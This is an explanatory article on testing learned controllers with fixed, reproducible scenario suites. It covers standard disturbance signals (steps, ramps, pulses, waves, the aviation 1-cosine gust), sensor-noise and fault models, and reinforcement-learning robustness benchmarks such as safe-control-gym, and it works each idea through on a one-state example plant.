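# Testing learned controllers with fixed disturbance and sensor-noise scenarios

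## Learned controllers, disturbances and test scenarios

A learned controller steers a physical or simulated system using a rule learned from data or by trial and error rather than derived by hand. Examples include a neural network that keeps a walking robot upright and a language model that picks the heating settings of an office building. One way to test such a controller is to run it through a fixed list of scenarios. Each scenario specifies what disturbs the system and how the sensors err at each moment, so that every controller faces the same conditions and anyone can repeat any run.

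### The feedback loop

In *ECE 486 Control Systems*, an introductory course at the University of Illinois, the *plant* is the system under control, sensors measure the quantity that matters, actuators act on the plant, and the controller turns sensor signals into actuator signals. The rule the controller uses to do this is the *control law*. With a thermostat, the room is the plant, the thermometer is the sensor and the furnace is the actuator. The target is the temperature on the dial, and the control law can be as simple as "heat whenever the reading is below the target". The room stays near the target when doors open, the weather changes or guests arrive, because the controller keeps measuring and correcting. Such events are *disturbances*, which are influences on the plant or its actuators that the controller did not command.

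FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to Åström and Murray's textbook on feedback, lists among the drawbacks of feedback that it can make a system unstable if used badly, and that it carries sensor noise into the motion of the plant. *Sensor noise* here means any difference between the measurement and the true state, whether random or systematic. Because the controller receives only the measurement, it corrects for measurement error just as it would for a real deviation.

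### What makes a controller learned

Engineers derive a conventional control law from a model of the plant, or tune a few parameters until the behaviour is acceptable. A learned controller usually has a great many parameters, and training sets them.

The best-known kind of learned controller is the reinforcement-learning policy, a network that improves by trial and error under a numerical reward. The table-tennis robot in *From Hitter to Player* (2026) uses one. The network takes in 130 numbers fifty times a second (recent ball positions, the state of the robot's body, where the racket should be and when) and outputs 29, which become position commands for the joints. An imitation network can have the same form, but it is trained without a reward to reproduce the recorded actions of a human operator or another controller. Vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a written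 instruction to robot movements, are mostly trained by imitation first. *RobustVLA* (2025) tries to make one more robust afterwards with reinforcement learning.

A planner instead uses a learned model to predict how the plant will respond, and searches at every step for the actions with the best predicted outcome. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) classifies this as inference-time planning. The usual form is model predictive control (MPC), in which the controller plans some way ahead, applies only the first action, measures, and plans again.

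Language models are the newest kind of learned controller. In *ThermoLLM* (2026), a language model plans heating and cooling setpoints for five zones of a building over the next 75 minutes. The building simulator applies the first 15 minutes of the plan, and the model then makes a new one. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, had an off-the-shelf language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. Some researchers go further and let the model choose the actuator settings directly, according to the overview in *From Detection to Action* (2026).

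In most of these systems, the learned part does not drive motors or valves directly. The policies in *Tune to Learn* (2026) send a robot arm position targets 50 times a second, and a conventional inner loop computes the torques 1,000 times a second. A test therefore exercises the whole stack, and its results no longer apply if someone retunes the inner loop, even if the network has not changed.

### Why engineers test these controllers instead of reading them

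With a simple control law, an engineer can often predict how the control loop will behave by solving its equations. The table-tennis network has hidden layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and about 235,000 weights and biases in total. An engineer can inspect every one of them and still not be able to tell what the robot will do when the ball arrives late.

Formal verification is a middle way between reading and testing. It tries to prove that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in some set. Researchers have run an annual competition since 2020, and the report on its sixth edition, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), still calls verification "an open problem". A network inside a feedback loop is even harder to verify because the property concerns the states of the plant, so the proof must also cover a model of the plant.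 *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists scalability and the narrow range of properties that the methods can express as current challenges. For a language model that reads a prompt and answers in text, it is not obvious what equation to start from. Most of the evidence about learned controllers therefore comes from running them.

### Where trouble enters

Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than sixty simulated tasks, sort the possible troubles by the place in the loop where they strike:

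- **Observations.** The controller receives a distorted version of the true state, because of sensor noise or delay.
- **Actions.** The controller commands one action and the plant receives another, because of an imprecise or faulty actuator.
- **The plant's own dynamics.** The plant behaves differently from the one the designers had in mind: a heavier load, a longer torso, less friction, wind.

An earlier benchmark, *safe-control-gym* (2021) by Yuan, Hall and colleagues, uses much the same division, as does *OmniPiano* (2026). *OmniPiano* exposes robot pianists to altered hand and piano readings, gaps between commanded and executed finger movements, and changes in gravity, key friction and starting pose. Both *Robust Gymnasium* and *OmniPiano* can also corrupt the reward, which affects a controller that is still learning but not a finished policy that no longer reads a reward.

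### A plant small enough to work by hand

Take a plant whose whole state is one number, x, with a target of 0. At each time step k it follows

x[k+1] = 0.9 x[k] + 0.1 (u[k] + d[k])

where u is the controller's command and d the disturbance. Left alone, the state loses a tenth of its value per step. The sensor delivers y[k] = x[k] + n[k], where n is the noise, and the controller answers with u[k] = −K y[k]. It pushes against whatever deviation it reads, and the gain K sets how hard.

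Let K = 4, let the disturbance be a constant d = 1, and start at x[0] = 0 with a perfect sensor.

1. At step 0 the reading is 0, so the command is 0 and the disturbance acts alone: x[1] = 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1.
2. At step 1 the command is −4 × 0.1 = −0.4, which leaves a net push of 0.6: x[2] = 0.09 + 0.06 = 0.15.
3. At step 2 the command is −0.6 and the net push 0.4: x[3] = 0.135 + 0.04 = 0.175.

The state rises gradually to 0.2 and stays there, compared with 1 without a controller. In general, it settles at d/(1 + K). A controller like this one, which responds only in proportion to the current error, reduces the effect of a constant disturbance but never removes it.

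Substituting the sensor and the controller into the plant equation puts the whole loop on one line:

x[k+1] = (0.9 − 0.1K) x[k] + 0.1 d[k] − 0.1K n[k]

This example shows all three entry points. The controller multiplies sensor noise by −K, so with K = 4 a sensor error of 0.1 becomes an unwanted command of −0.4. The disturbance d is added to the command as it enters the plant. In a plant this small, a gust of wind and a constant actuator offset are equivalent, although Gu and colleagues would classify them separately. A change in the dynamics alters the plant's coefficients. If 0.9 is really 0.95, the state settles at about 0.222 instead of 0.2.

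The line also shows why K cannot be arbitrarily large. Once K passes 19, the factor in front of x[k] drops below −1 and the state swings from side to side, further each time. In the Illinois course's basic formula, the effect of the disturbance vanishes as the gain goes to infinity, but that formula describes only a loop that has come to rest.

K stands in for whatever training would choose. This makes testing easier in one respect, because the loop is linear. If x starts at 0 and there is no noise, doubling the disturbance doubles every value of x. A trained network is generally nonlinear, so its response to a disturbance of 1 may be a poor guide to its response to a disturbance of 2.

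### Scenarios and suites

A *scenario* is one fully specified test. A *suite* is a fixed list of scenarios together with a rule for combining their scores. For the small plant, a complete scenario looks like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Initial state | x[0] = 0 |
| Target | 0 |
| Plant parameters | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Disturbance signal | d[k] = 1 at every step |
| Noise sequence | values between −0.075 and 0.075, from seed 7 |
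| Duration | 50 steps |
| Scoring rule | largest distance of the true x from the target; pass if it never exceeds 0.3 |

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has similar requirements for test cases. Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018), in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, list them: an identifier, a reference to the thing under test, its configuration, the environmental conditions, the input data with their time sequences, and the expected behaviour with acceptable variations. They also distinguish three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a description in words, such as a car following a truck round a bend. A logical scenario gives ranges for speeds and distances, and a concrete scenario fixes one value for each. Only concrete scenarios make a run reproducible, so a fixed suite has to consist of them, however they were chosen.

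Iscan and Temiz (2026), in *Autopilot-Preserving Residual Q-Learning with HJB-Inspired Finite-Action Risk Filtering*, list 20 such scenarios for a simulated fixed-wing drone, all in the same format. The first is a low orbit in a turbulent crosswind, on a circle 200 metres across. It lasts 45 seconds and uses seed 4101, with a commanded altitude of 180 metres and airspeed of 30 metres per second.

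A computer normally produces "random" noise by repeatedly applying a fixed rule to a starting number, called the seed. A simple example is a rule that multiplies a number by 5, adds 3 and keeps the remainder after division by 16. Starting from seed 7, it gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15 and so on, with no obvious pattern. Subtracting 7.5 from each number and dividing by 100 gives the noise sequence in the table, which begins −0.015, −0.065, 0.005, 0.035. Real generators use far better rules, but the principle is the same. With K = 4, this noise changes the first three states from 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 to 0.106, 0.179 and 0.1875. Every replay gives the same result if the software and the order of the draws stay the same.

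*Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), a study of learned planners, generates its test disturbances from seed 42 with a separate random number generator, so the rest of the program cannot change the order of the random draws. Changing the seed has no effect on a test without randomness. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of Residual DDPG-Augmented Computed Torque Control* (2026) used ten seeds to test a simulated leg-rehabilitation robot. The results were identical across seeds in the cases without random disturbances and varied in the cases with them.

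### What a suite is for

Fixed scenarios are most commonly used to compare controllers. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) first flies each drone controller with no disturbance. After tuning, all of them can perform about equally well in that case, so differences have to come from harder conditions. Rosenthal tested four control arrangements on a simulated column, using identical scenarios and seeds, and found that the ranking depended on the task. The language model clearly beat a conventional MPC controller at reaching new targets away from the column's normal operating point, where the ratio of its accumulated error to the MPC's had an upper confidence bound of 0.361. Its error was about ten times larger than the MPC's when the task was to hold steady against a disturbance. The evidence comes from that one simulated column, though a second language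 model also failed at disturbance rejection.

Iscan and Temiz ran the plain autopilot and two learned supervisors through all 20 of their scenarios. The mean path error was 338.6 metres for the autopilot, 88.8 for the simpler supervisor and 44.8 for their own, while airspeed errors went up. They used one seed per scenario and warn that the spread across scenarios therefore cannot replace repeated trials.

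A suite also catches regressions, meaning conditions that the old version of a controller handled and the new one does not. Retraining makes these likely, because the same recipe with a different training seed produces a different network. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) reports that three trainings of one type of walking policy survived an average of 54.0% of the time across 60 disturbance conditions, with a standard deviation of 5.6 percentage points. The structured policies that the paper proposes averaged 77.3%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points. Three trainings are few, but the difference suggests that some recipes need rechecking more than others. In the small plant, if retraining moves K from 4 to 2, the state settles around 0.33 and the controller fails the scenario in the table, which it passed with K = 4.

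Testing also informs the decision to deploy a controller. For highly automated cars, Menzel and colleagues consider proof by test mileage economically unacceptable and propose deliberately varied scenarios instead. Deployment can be limited to certain tasks. Rosenthal advises leaving routine regulation to MPC and using the language model, behind a safety check, only where the targets need replanning. Iscan and Temiz stop well short of recommending flight. They ran all their tests in simulation and list hardware tests and controlled flight trials as next steps.

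## Steps, ramps, pulses and waves as test disturbances

The small plant's scenario used the simplest standard disturbance, a constant push of 1 that starts immediately. Engineers also use a few other standard shapes, each specified by two or three numbers. Real gusts and collisions rarely have these shapes, but the shapes are useful because anyone can regenerate them from a formula and because they expose different weaknesses in a controller.

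In the formulas below, k counts time steps, and the disturbance d is zero before its onset at step k0. Unless stated otherwise, the small plant has K = 4, a perfect sensor, x[0] = 0 and k0 = 0, so the loop reduces to x[k+1] = 0.5 x[k] + 0.1 d[k].

### Steps

d[k] = A for k ≥ k0

A step has an onset time and a size A. It represents a lasting change, such as a heavier load on a robot arm or a valve that sticks slightly open. A step test reveals whether the controller leaves a lasting error.

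The small plant again settles at A/(1 + K), or 0.2 for a step of 1, and no finite gain removes that error. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, explains why with the example of a robot climbing a slope, which needs a constant drive force to balance gravity. A proportional controller produces force only when there is an error, so some error has to remain, and the robot climbs more slowly than its target speed.

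The classical remedy is integral action, which adds a term that depends on the running sum of all readings so far:

u[k] = −K y[k] − Ki (y[0] + y[1] + … + y[k])

While error remains, the sum keeps growing and so does the correction. The loop can settle only when the error is zero and the sum has reached the value that cancels the disturbance. With Ki = 0.5 and a step of 1, that value is 2. The state rises through 0.1, 0.145 and 0.160, then falls, and stays below 0.01 from step 29 onwards.

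A learned controller that computes its command from the current reading alone keeps no running sum of past errors. Unless it has been trained to cancel a particular constant push, it will settle off target under that push, as a proportional controller does. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) adds an integrator to the policy by hand. An extra network output feeds the integrator, whose value is added to the command, and a modified reward trains the network to rely on the integrator for the steady part of the command. *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024) puts the integral term in the reward instead, and reports a smaller lasting error without large spikes in the state.

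A controller that passes a step test in simulation can still hold a steady offset from its target in real flight. *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021) describes a drone controller that had learned to use integral action against simulated disturbances. In real flight, it still held its attitude consistently to one side of the target. Several changes to the integrator reduced the offset, but none removed it. Estimating the offset and adding it to the controller's target worked.

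Integral action also cannot correct a step error in the sensor. If the sensor reads 0.1 too high, the integral term drives the reading to zero and leaves the true state at −0.1.

### Ramps

d[k] = s (k − k0) for k ≥ k0

A ramp has an onset, a slope s and, in practice, a level at which it stops. Examples are wind that builds up over an hour and a filter that slowly clogs. Ramps test for lag, because a controller that copes with any constant disturbance may still fall behind one that keeps changing.

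With a slope of 0.01, the proportional controller's error never settles. After the first few steps it grows by s/(1 + K) = 0.002 per step:

x[k] ≈ 0.002 k − 0.004

The state is at 0.096 after 50 steps and exceeds 0.3 only after about 150. If this ramp replaced the step in the earlier 50-step scenario, with its limit of 0.3, the controller would pass comfortably, but it would fail a test that ran much past 150 steps, so the result depends on the ramp's duration as well as its slope.

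Integral action turns the growing error into a constant one. To match the ramp, the integral term must grow by s at every step. It grows by Ki times the current reading, so the reading must settle at s/Ki, which is 0.01/0.5 = 0.02.

The general rule behind these results is the internal model principle, which *Physical AI* states with its conditions. A stable loop can cancel a disturbance exactly, and keep doing so when the plant's parameters shift a little, only if it contains something that can generate the same kind of signal. One running sum can generate a constant, so it cancels steps. A ramp needs a second sum, taken over the first, and a sine wave needs an oscillator at the same frequency. These extra terms make the loop harder to keep stable. The sums also keep growing when the actuator reaches its limit, even though the extra command has no effect.

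### Impulses and pulses

d[k] = A for k0 ≤ k < k0 + w

A pulse has an onset, a size and a width w. An ideal impulse is infinitely short and infinitely strong. In a simulation that advances in steps, the closest approximation is a pulse one step wide. Pulses represent a kick, a collision or a brief electrical fault. Because the push ends quickly, the test measures recovery: how far the plant moves from its target, whether it overshoots on the way back, and how long it takes to settle.

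After a one-step pulse of 1, the small plant's state goes to 0.1, and the error then halves at every time step (0.05, 0.025, 0.0125). Raising the gain to 16 improves the result of a step test, cutting the lasting error from 0.2 to 1/17, or about 0.06. After the pulse, however, the state now swings from one side of the target to the other (0.1, −0.07, 0.049, −0.034), which engineers call poor damping. It takes until time step 8 to get within 0.01 of the target, compared with time step 5 at the lower gain. If calm recovery is what matters, someone who tests only with steps and measures only the lasting error would pick the wrong controller.

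The integral controller has a smaller flaw of the same kind. The state falls quickly from 0.1 to 0.045 and then 0.015, but it overshoots the target to about −0.013 and returns slowly. It overshoots because the controller's sum built up during the pulse, and only readings of the opposite sign can bring that sum back to zero.

### Sine, triangle and sawtooth waves

d[k] = A sin(2π (k − k0)/P)

A sine wave has an amplitude A and a period P. It tests sensitivity by frequency, because a controller can handle a slow push well and a faster one of the same size badly. Once the start has died away, a linear loop responds to a sine disturbance with a sine of the same period, so a single number per period describes the result. For the small plant and A = 1, the amplitude of x is:

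| Period P (steps) | K = 4 | K = 4 and Ki = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.200 | 0.061 |
| 100 | 0.199 | 0.111 |
| 20 | 0.183 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.151 | 0.164 |
| 4 | 0.089 | 0.092 |

Integral action helps a great deal against slow waves but slightly worsens control against waves with periods of 20 time steps or fewer. The summed error takes time to build up, and by then the disturbance has changed direction. Testing with only steps and very slow waves would not reveal this problem.

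*Physical AI* expresses the same trade-off with a sensitivity function, S = 1/(1 + L), where L is the combined response of plant and controller at a given frequency. S is the ratio of the disturbance's effect with feedback to its effect without feedback. For a constant push, the small plant has L = K, so S = 1/(1 + K), as in the step test. The monograph concludes that feedback moves sensitivity from some frequencies to others rather than erasing uncertainty.

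Triangle and sawtooth waves have straight edges. If r is the fraction of the current period that has elapsed, running from 0 to 1, then:

- sawtooth: d[k] = A r
- triangle: d[k] = A (1 − |2r − 1|)

The sawtooth climbs steadily to A and then drops instantly to zero, so every period contains a ramp and a step. The triangle climbs and descends at the same rate and is closer to a sine. Neither wave goes below zero in this form, so each adds a constant disturbance of about A/2 to the oscillation, and a controller without integral action will also settle off target on average. Many definitions centre the wave on zero instead, so a test report has to give the offset as well as the height and period.

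For a linear loop, an engineer could calculate the response to all the other shapes from the responses to sine waves over a wide enough range of frequencies. This doesn't work for a nonlinear network, which is the main reason to run the shapes separately.

### A gust from the aviation rules

Aircraft designers have had to agree on a standard disturbance, and theirs is neither a step nor a sine. The US rule for transport aeroplanes, printed in eCFR's *Gust and turbulence loads*, prescribes a smooth single bump. FAA's *Dynamic Gust Loads* (2014), the aviation regulator's guidance on complying with the rule, calls it the "1-cosine" profile:

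U(s) = (Uds/2) (1 − cos(πs/H)) for 0 ≤ s ≤ 2H

U is the gust velocity, s is the distance the aeroplane has flown into the gust, H is the distance at which the gust peaks, and Uds is the peak velocity. The gust starts from nothing, peaks at s = H and is gone at s = 2H, without any sudden jump. Longer gusts are also stronger:

Uds = Uref Fg (H/350)^(1/6), with H in feet

Uref is a reference velocity that depends on altitude, and Fg is a factor of at most 1 that allows for how an aeroplane divides its flying time between altitudes. At sea level and design cruising speed, Uref is 56 feet per second (17 metres per second), so with Fg set to 1 the peak velocity is 56 feet per second for the longest gust in the rule (H = 350 feet) and about 37 feet per second for the shortest (H = 30 feet). According to the FAA, the reference velocities represent gusts that occur once in 70,000 flight hours. Few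 disturbances used to test learned controllers have sizes chosen on a similar basis.

The rule requires enough values of H between 30 and 350 feet to find the critical response for each load, and the FAA says that 10 to 20 values have been acceptable in the past. In the small plant, the worst gust length depends on the controller, so a tester who does not know the controller cannot choose a single length in advance. The gusts here have the same shape as the rule's, with a peak of 1 and H measured in time steps. Under the proportional controller, longer gusts are always worse, with the state peaking at 0.174 for H = 5 and approaching 0.2 as the gust lengthens. With integral action, the state peaks at 0.12 for H = 2, 0.150 for H = 6 and 0.138 for H = 10, so the worst gust has an intermediate length.

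The rule covers loads on the aeroplane's structure, not how well a controller tracks its target, but two of its precautions also apply to testing learned controllers. The FAA advises continuing the calculation after the gust has passed, since the largest load can come late. The rule also requires gusts in both directions, and the FAA notes that with strong nonlinearities the largest positive and negative loads may differ. Learned controllers also need testing in both directions, because ordinary training does not force a network to respond the same way to a push from the left as to a push from the right.

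### Injecting the signals with safe-control-gym

Safe-control-gym, a benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, can add these signals identically in every test. It simulates a cart-pole (a cart on a rail that has to keep a hinged pole upright) and two simplified drones, one that moves only up and down and one that moves in a vertical plane. The tasks are to hold still or to follow a path. A disturbance can enter at any of the three points in the loop described earlier. On the cart-pole, a disturbance of the action is an extra force on the cart. A disturbance of the observation is a signal added to the measured state. A disturbance of the dynamics is an outside force that the physics engine applies to the robot's body, such as a tap on the pole or wind on the drone.

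Yuan and colleagues list white noise (a fresh random value at each step), steps and impulses as the signals available for actions and observations. A configuration file in YAML, a plain-text format, records the task, constraints and disturbances, so another group can load it and rebuild the same set-up.

The *Disturbances* guide for pc-gym, a package of simulated process-control tasks, describes a different method, in which the user supplies an array with one value per time step, for example for the temperature of an inlet stream. The array can describe any shape, and loading it again replays the disturbance. The package also adds the disturbance to the state that the learning agent works with. A controller that can read the disturbance directly has an easier task than one that must infer it from the error, so results from the two set-ups are not comparable. Scripted disturbances also work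 on hardware. The remotely operated pendulum at Chalmers, a technical university in Sweden, accepts a torque pulse with a set start time, duration and size.

In a demonstration, Yuan and colleagues varied the pole's length and added white noise to the cart's input. A controller trained against an adversary that disturbed the input handled input noise well but changes in pole length less well. Model-based controllers seemed less affected by the changes in pole length than model-free learned ones, possibly because even an inexact model helps.

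### Five signals, three entry points, four agents

The most systematic use of these signals on learned controllers is now four years old. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, used safe-control-gym to compare four reinforcement-learning agents on the cart-pole:

- PPO (proximal policy optimisation) and SAC (soft actor-critic), two widely used general-purpose algorithms.
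- RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning), which trains the agent against a second learner that tries to destabilise it.
- RAP, a variant of RARL with a whole population of such adversaries.

All four learned the task without injected disturbances, apart from the adversaries that belong to RARL and RAP. Training used random starting states, and the tests used a single fixed one. The researchers then injected white noise, steps, impulses, sawtooth waves and triangle waves at each of the three entry points, starting at levels where all or most agents succeeded and raising the severity until all failed. The step and the impulse both began two time steps into the run, and the impulse lasted two time steps. Glossop (2022) adds in her own account of the experiments, *Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym*, that the periodic tests varied only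 the height of the wave and kept its period, sign and offset fixed.

Each result is an average over 25 runs of at most 250 time steps. The runs differ under white noise, but for a step from a fixed starting state they would all be identical if the agent acts without randomness. Averaging them would then not make the result more reliable. The score is near 1 when the cart and pole stay at their target with little effort, and falls towards 0 as they stray.

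| Signal | Dynamics (tap on the pole) | Action (force on the cart) | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Steady loss for all, few differences | All hold up well, RAP slightly ahead | All hold up well, PPO ahead at high levels |
| Step | Large loss at small sizes, RARL marginally ahead | PPO almost ideal up to about 5 newtons | Sudden drop, PPO best overall |
| Impulse | Sudden drop, PPO best | Sudden drop, RAP the first to fail | Hardly any effect, even at very high values |
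| Sawtooth | Low robustness, RARL ahead at small sizes | PPO best, SAC weak | Score soon falls to zero for all |
| Triangle | Slightly worse than sawtooth | Slightly worse than sawtooth | Falls even earlier |

The impulse results surprised Glossop and colleagues, who had expected a short push to be easier to survive than a lasting one. The small plant cannot reproduce the effect, because it is linear and stable and recovers from a pulse of any size. A cart-pole is unstable, and beyond a certain angle the pole falls whatever the controller does, so the score drops sharply once the pulse is strong enough. The action impulse was also much larger than the action steps. Glossop illustrates the impulse at 110 newtons and the steps at 2 and 4.5. An impulse in the observations, by contrast, gives the controller two bad readings before the correct ones resume.

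The triangle wave did slightly more damage than the sawtooth, even though the sawtooth has sudden drops. This may be because a triangle wave has a larger component at its fundamental frequency than a sawtooth of the same height, with an amplitude of about 0.41 of the height compared with 0.32. Glossop and colleagues do not offer this explanation, and it cannot be checked from their results because they tested only one period.

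One of the paper's two main conclusions is that all four agents tolerated disturbances in their actions better than disturbances in observations or dynamics. This is plausible, since a controller can cancel a force on the cart directly but can counter a tap on the pole only by moving the cart. The comparison is loose, however, because there is no common scale for judging when two of these disturbances are equally severe. The action disturbance is in newtons on the cart, the dynamics disturbance in newtons on the pole, and the observation disturbance in metres, radians and their rates. The ranking of agents is also less firm than it appears in the table. Because the score is divided by the length of the run, SAC sometimes scored higher by failing sooner.

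The other conclusion is that the agents designed for robustness did about as well as the ordinary ones. RARL and RAP led in a few cells of the table, and PPO led in more. In supplementary tests scored by tracking error, RARL with its strongest adversary gained some robustness but did worse than PPO at the basic task. Its error was about half of PPO's under random taps of up to 1 newton (9.5 compared with 20.1), but much higher without any disturbance (6.8 compared with 0.2).

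### Training with disturbances

Glossop and colleagues tested whether adding disturbances to training helps. They trained PPO and RAP with white noise at various levels for a million steps each, then tested them at various noise levels. The best results nearly always came from agents trained with little or no noise. Training with noise on the dynamics gave a small improvement when the test noise was also high. Noise on the actions brought no clear benefit, and noise on the observations almost completely ruined the controller. Training PPO with dynamics noise for up to a million more steps did not help either. Glossop and colleagues suggest that the agent may fail to learn the cart-pole and the noise at the same time.

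Varying the plant during training worked much better. In another supplementary test, PPO was trained on cart-poles with randomly chosen pole lengths, pole masses and cart masses, which is called domain randomisation. With the widest range, the error under taps fell from 20.6 to 1.5, and the error with all three parameters 50% above normal fell from 17.3 to 0.18. The error without any disturbance rose only from 0.18 to 0.28. The agents had not been trained with taps, so the benefit extended to a new kind of disturbance. Domain randomisation had no clear advantage on the harder task of flying a simulated drone round a circle.

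Later results on noise differ from those of the 2022 cart-pole experiments, which suggested that training with noise seldom helps. Gu and colleagues tested ordinary PPO and SAC on a simulated two-legged runner with random noise on its observations or actions. Performance fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the agents had not been trained with it. In their tests of safety-constrained learning, one algorithm did better when trained with disturbances than without. The robots and noise levels differ from those of 2022, so neither result refutes the other, but the earlier conclusion now looks specific to the cart-pole experiments.

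The finding about robust algorithms has held up better, though the evidence is mixed. Gu and colleagues found that OMPO, which is designed for changing dynamics, lost much of its performance when gravity, wind or the robot's shape varied. Of three other robust algorithms, one was clearly steadier than the other two. *DR-SAC* (2025) proposes a robust version of SAC and tests it on a cart-pole with noise of standard deviation 0.2 and 0.3. It reports an improvement of more than 75% over ordinary SAC and DDPG, another standard algorithm. All the agents had first reached the same average reward without disturbances, which makes the comparison fairer. RFQI, an earlier robust algorithm, did poorly in some tests. These results come from the paper that proposes DR-SAC, so they are not independent. The tests vary noise and plant parameters, so they do not show how DR-SAC would handle a two-step impulse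 or a sawtooth in its observations.

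## Sensor noise and sensor faults that can be replayed

Most of the tests so far used a perfect sensor on the small plant. Real sensors err in several ways, and a suite needs to describe each error exactly, because nobody can repeat a scenario that specifies only "a noisy sensor".

### Models of noise and faults

In the table, x is the small plant's state, y is its reading and n is its noise. At each step, e[k] is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A test suite can store these draws as a list or regenerate them from a seed.

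| Error | Formula | What a replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian noise | n[k] = s e[k] | s and the draws |
| Noise proportional to the signal | n[k] = σ x[k] e[k] | σ and the draws |
| Time-correlated noise | n[k] = ρ n[k−1] + s √(1 − ρ²) e[k] | s, ρ, the starting value and the draws |
| Drift (a random walk) | n[k] = n[k−1] + v e[k] | v, the starting value and the draws |
| Constant bias | n[k] = b | b |
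| Rounding | y[k] = q × round(x[k]/q) | q and the rule for halves |
| Delay of m steps | y[k] = x[k−m] | m and the readings for the first m steps |
| Dropped readings | no reading at certain steps | the list of steps and what the controller receives instead |
| Frozen reading | y[k] = x[k0] for k0 ≤ k < k0 + w | the start k0 and the length w |

If the plant has several sensors, the suite also has to record which of them each error affects.

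A test suite can store independent noise, time-correlated noise, drift and bias as a list of errors computed in advance, because they do not depend on what the plant does. The errors from proportional noise, rounding, delay and freezing depend on the path the plant takes, which differs between controllers. A list recorded with one controller would be wrong for another, so the suite has to store the rule that produces each error and apply it during the run.

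In time-correlated noise with ρ = 0.9, each error includes nine tenths of the previous one. The square root in the formula keeps the standard deviation at s for any ρ. The standard deviation of a random walk grows without limit. With v = 0.01 and a start at zero, it is 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.2 after 400, so the severity of a drift test depends on how long it runs.

Rounding, delay and missing readings are not random once the suite fixes their details, but they can greatly change how a loop behaves. In the small plant with K = 4 and a step disturbance of 1, the state normally rises to 0.2 and stays there. If the sensor rounds to the nearest 0.5, the controller reads 0 until the state passes 0.25, then reads 0.5 and pushes back too hard. The state keeps moving between about 0.13 and 0.32, and at step 6 it exceeds the limit of 0.3 from the first example scenario.

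A delay of one step gives

x[k+1] = 0.9 x[k] − 0.1K x[k−1] + 0.1 d[k]

which is stable only for gains below 10, compared with 19 without the delay. A controller with K = 4 still settles. With K = 14, which works well on a prompt sensor, the swings grow by about 18% per step.

When readings are dropped, the value the software substitutes matters as much as which steps are missing. Suppose the sensor fails permanently after the state has settled at 0.2. If the software repeats the last reading, the command stays at −0.8 and the state at 0.2, but if it substitutes zero, the command changes to 0 and the state climbs towards 1.

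A frozen sensor keeps repeating the same reading, so a test with a constant disturbance cannot reveal the fault. But if the disturbance rises from 1 to 2 during the freeze, the state moves toward 1.2 instead of 0.4 and reaches 0.85 within ten steps. The controller would pass a test of either the freeze or the larger disturbance alone.

### Frozen and drifting sensors in a cooling plant

Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, include such faults in a simulator of a large chilled-water plant. The learning agent chooses settings such as the number of chillers and the temperature of the water leaving them. The faults represent problems that the researchers had seen in real industrial systems:

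- **Frozen sensors.** Selected readings keep their value for a random length of time, which tests how the agent copes with missing information.
- **Sensor drift.** Time-correlated noise affects measurements that the simulator picks at random at the start of each run. The agent then has partially false information.
- **Frozen controls.** Selected settings stop responding for a random time, and the agent has to notice and try something else.

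A test suite would have to record which sensors or controls the simulator picked and how long each fault lasted to replay any of these. Chervonyi and colleagues suggest a varied set of "frozen" scenarios as a test bed, where "frozen" means that the scenarios are fixed, not that sensors are stuck.

The paper is more useful as a catalogue of faults than as evidence about controllers. It compares three reinforcement-learning algorithms on four tasks and reports no results with sensor faults. Each run covers 50 minutes of plant time, in 10 steps of 5 minutes, so a slow drift has little time to show. The researchers did not release the code.

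### Why a suite needs noise and disturbances together

The small plant shows how sensor noise changes the ranking of controllers. Its loop was

x[k+1] = (0.9 − 0.1K) x[k] + 0.1 d[k] − 0.1K n[k]

Let the noise be independent from step to step, with variance s². Once the start has died away, the variance V of the state is the same at every step. Each step multiplies the state by (0.9 − 0.1K) and adds fresh noise multiplied by −0.1K. The fresh noise is independent of the current state, so the variances add:

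V = (0.9 − 0.1K)² V + (0.1K)² s²

V = (0.1K)² s² / (1 − (0.9 − 0.1K)²)

A step disturbance of 1 adds its lasting error of 1/(1 + K). The root-mean-square error with both is √(1/(1 + K)² + V). With s = 0.2, four gains compare as follows:

| Gain K | Step only | Noise only | Step and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.092 | 0.220 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.190 |
| 14 | 0.067 | 0.323 | 0.330 |

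K = 14 does best on the step alone, a controller that does nothing does best on the noise alone, and K = 7 does best on the two combined. Adding the separate scores would not reliably give the combined result, because the two errors combine as squares here and less predictably in a nonlinear loop.

Comparing K = 4 with K = 14 isolates the effect of the gain. The factor in front of x[k] is 0.5 for K = 4 and −0.5 for K = 14, so errors shrink equally fast in both loops. The higher gain amplifies sensor errors 3.5 times as much, which makes the variance that noise causes in x about 12 times larger. K = 14 is better when s is below about 0.12, and K = 4 is better above that. The higher gain also demands more of the actuator. With s = 0.2, the standard deviation of the command is 5.3 for K = 14 and 0.9 for K = 4, although a steady command of only about 1 is enough to cancel the disturbance.

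### The general trade-off

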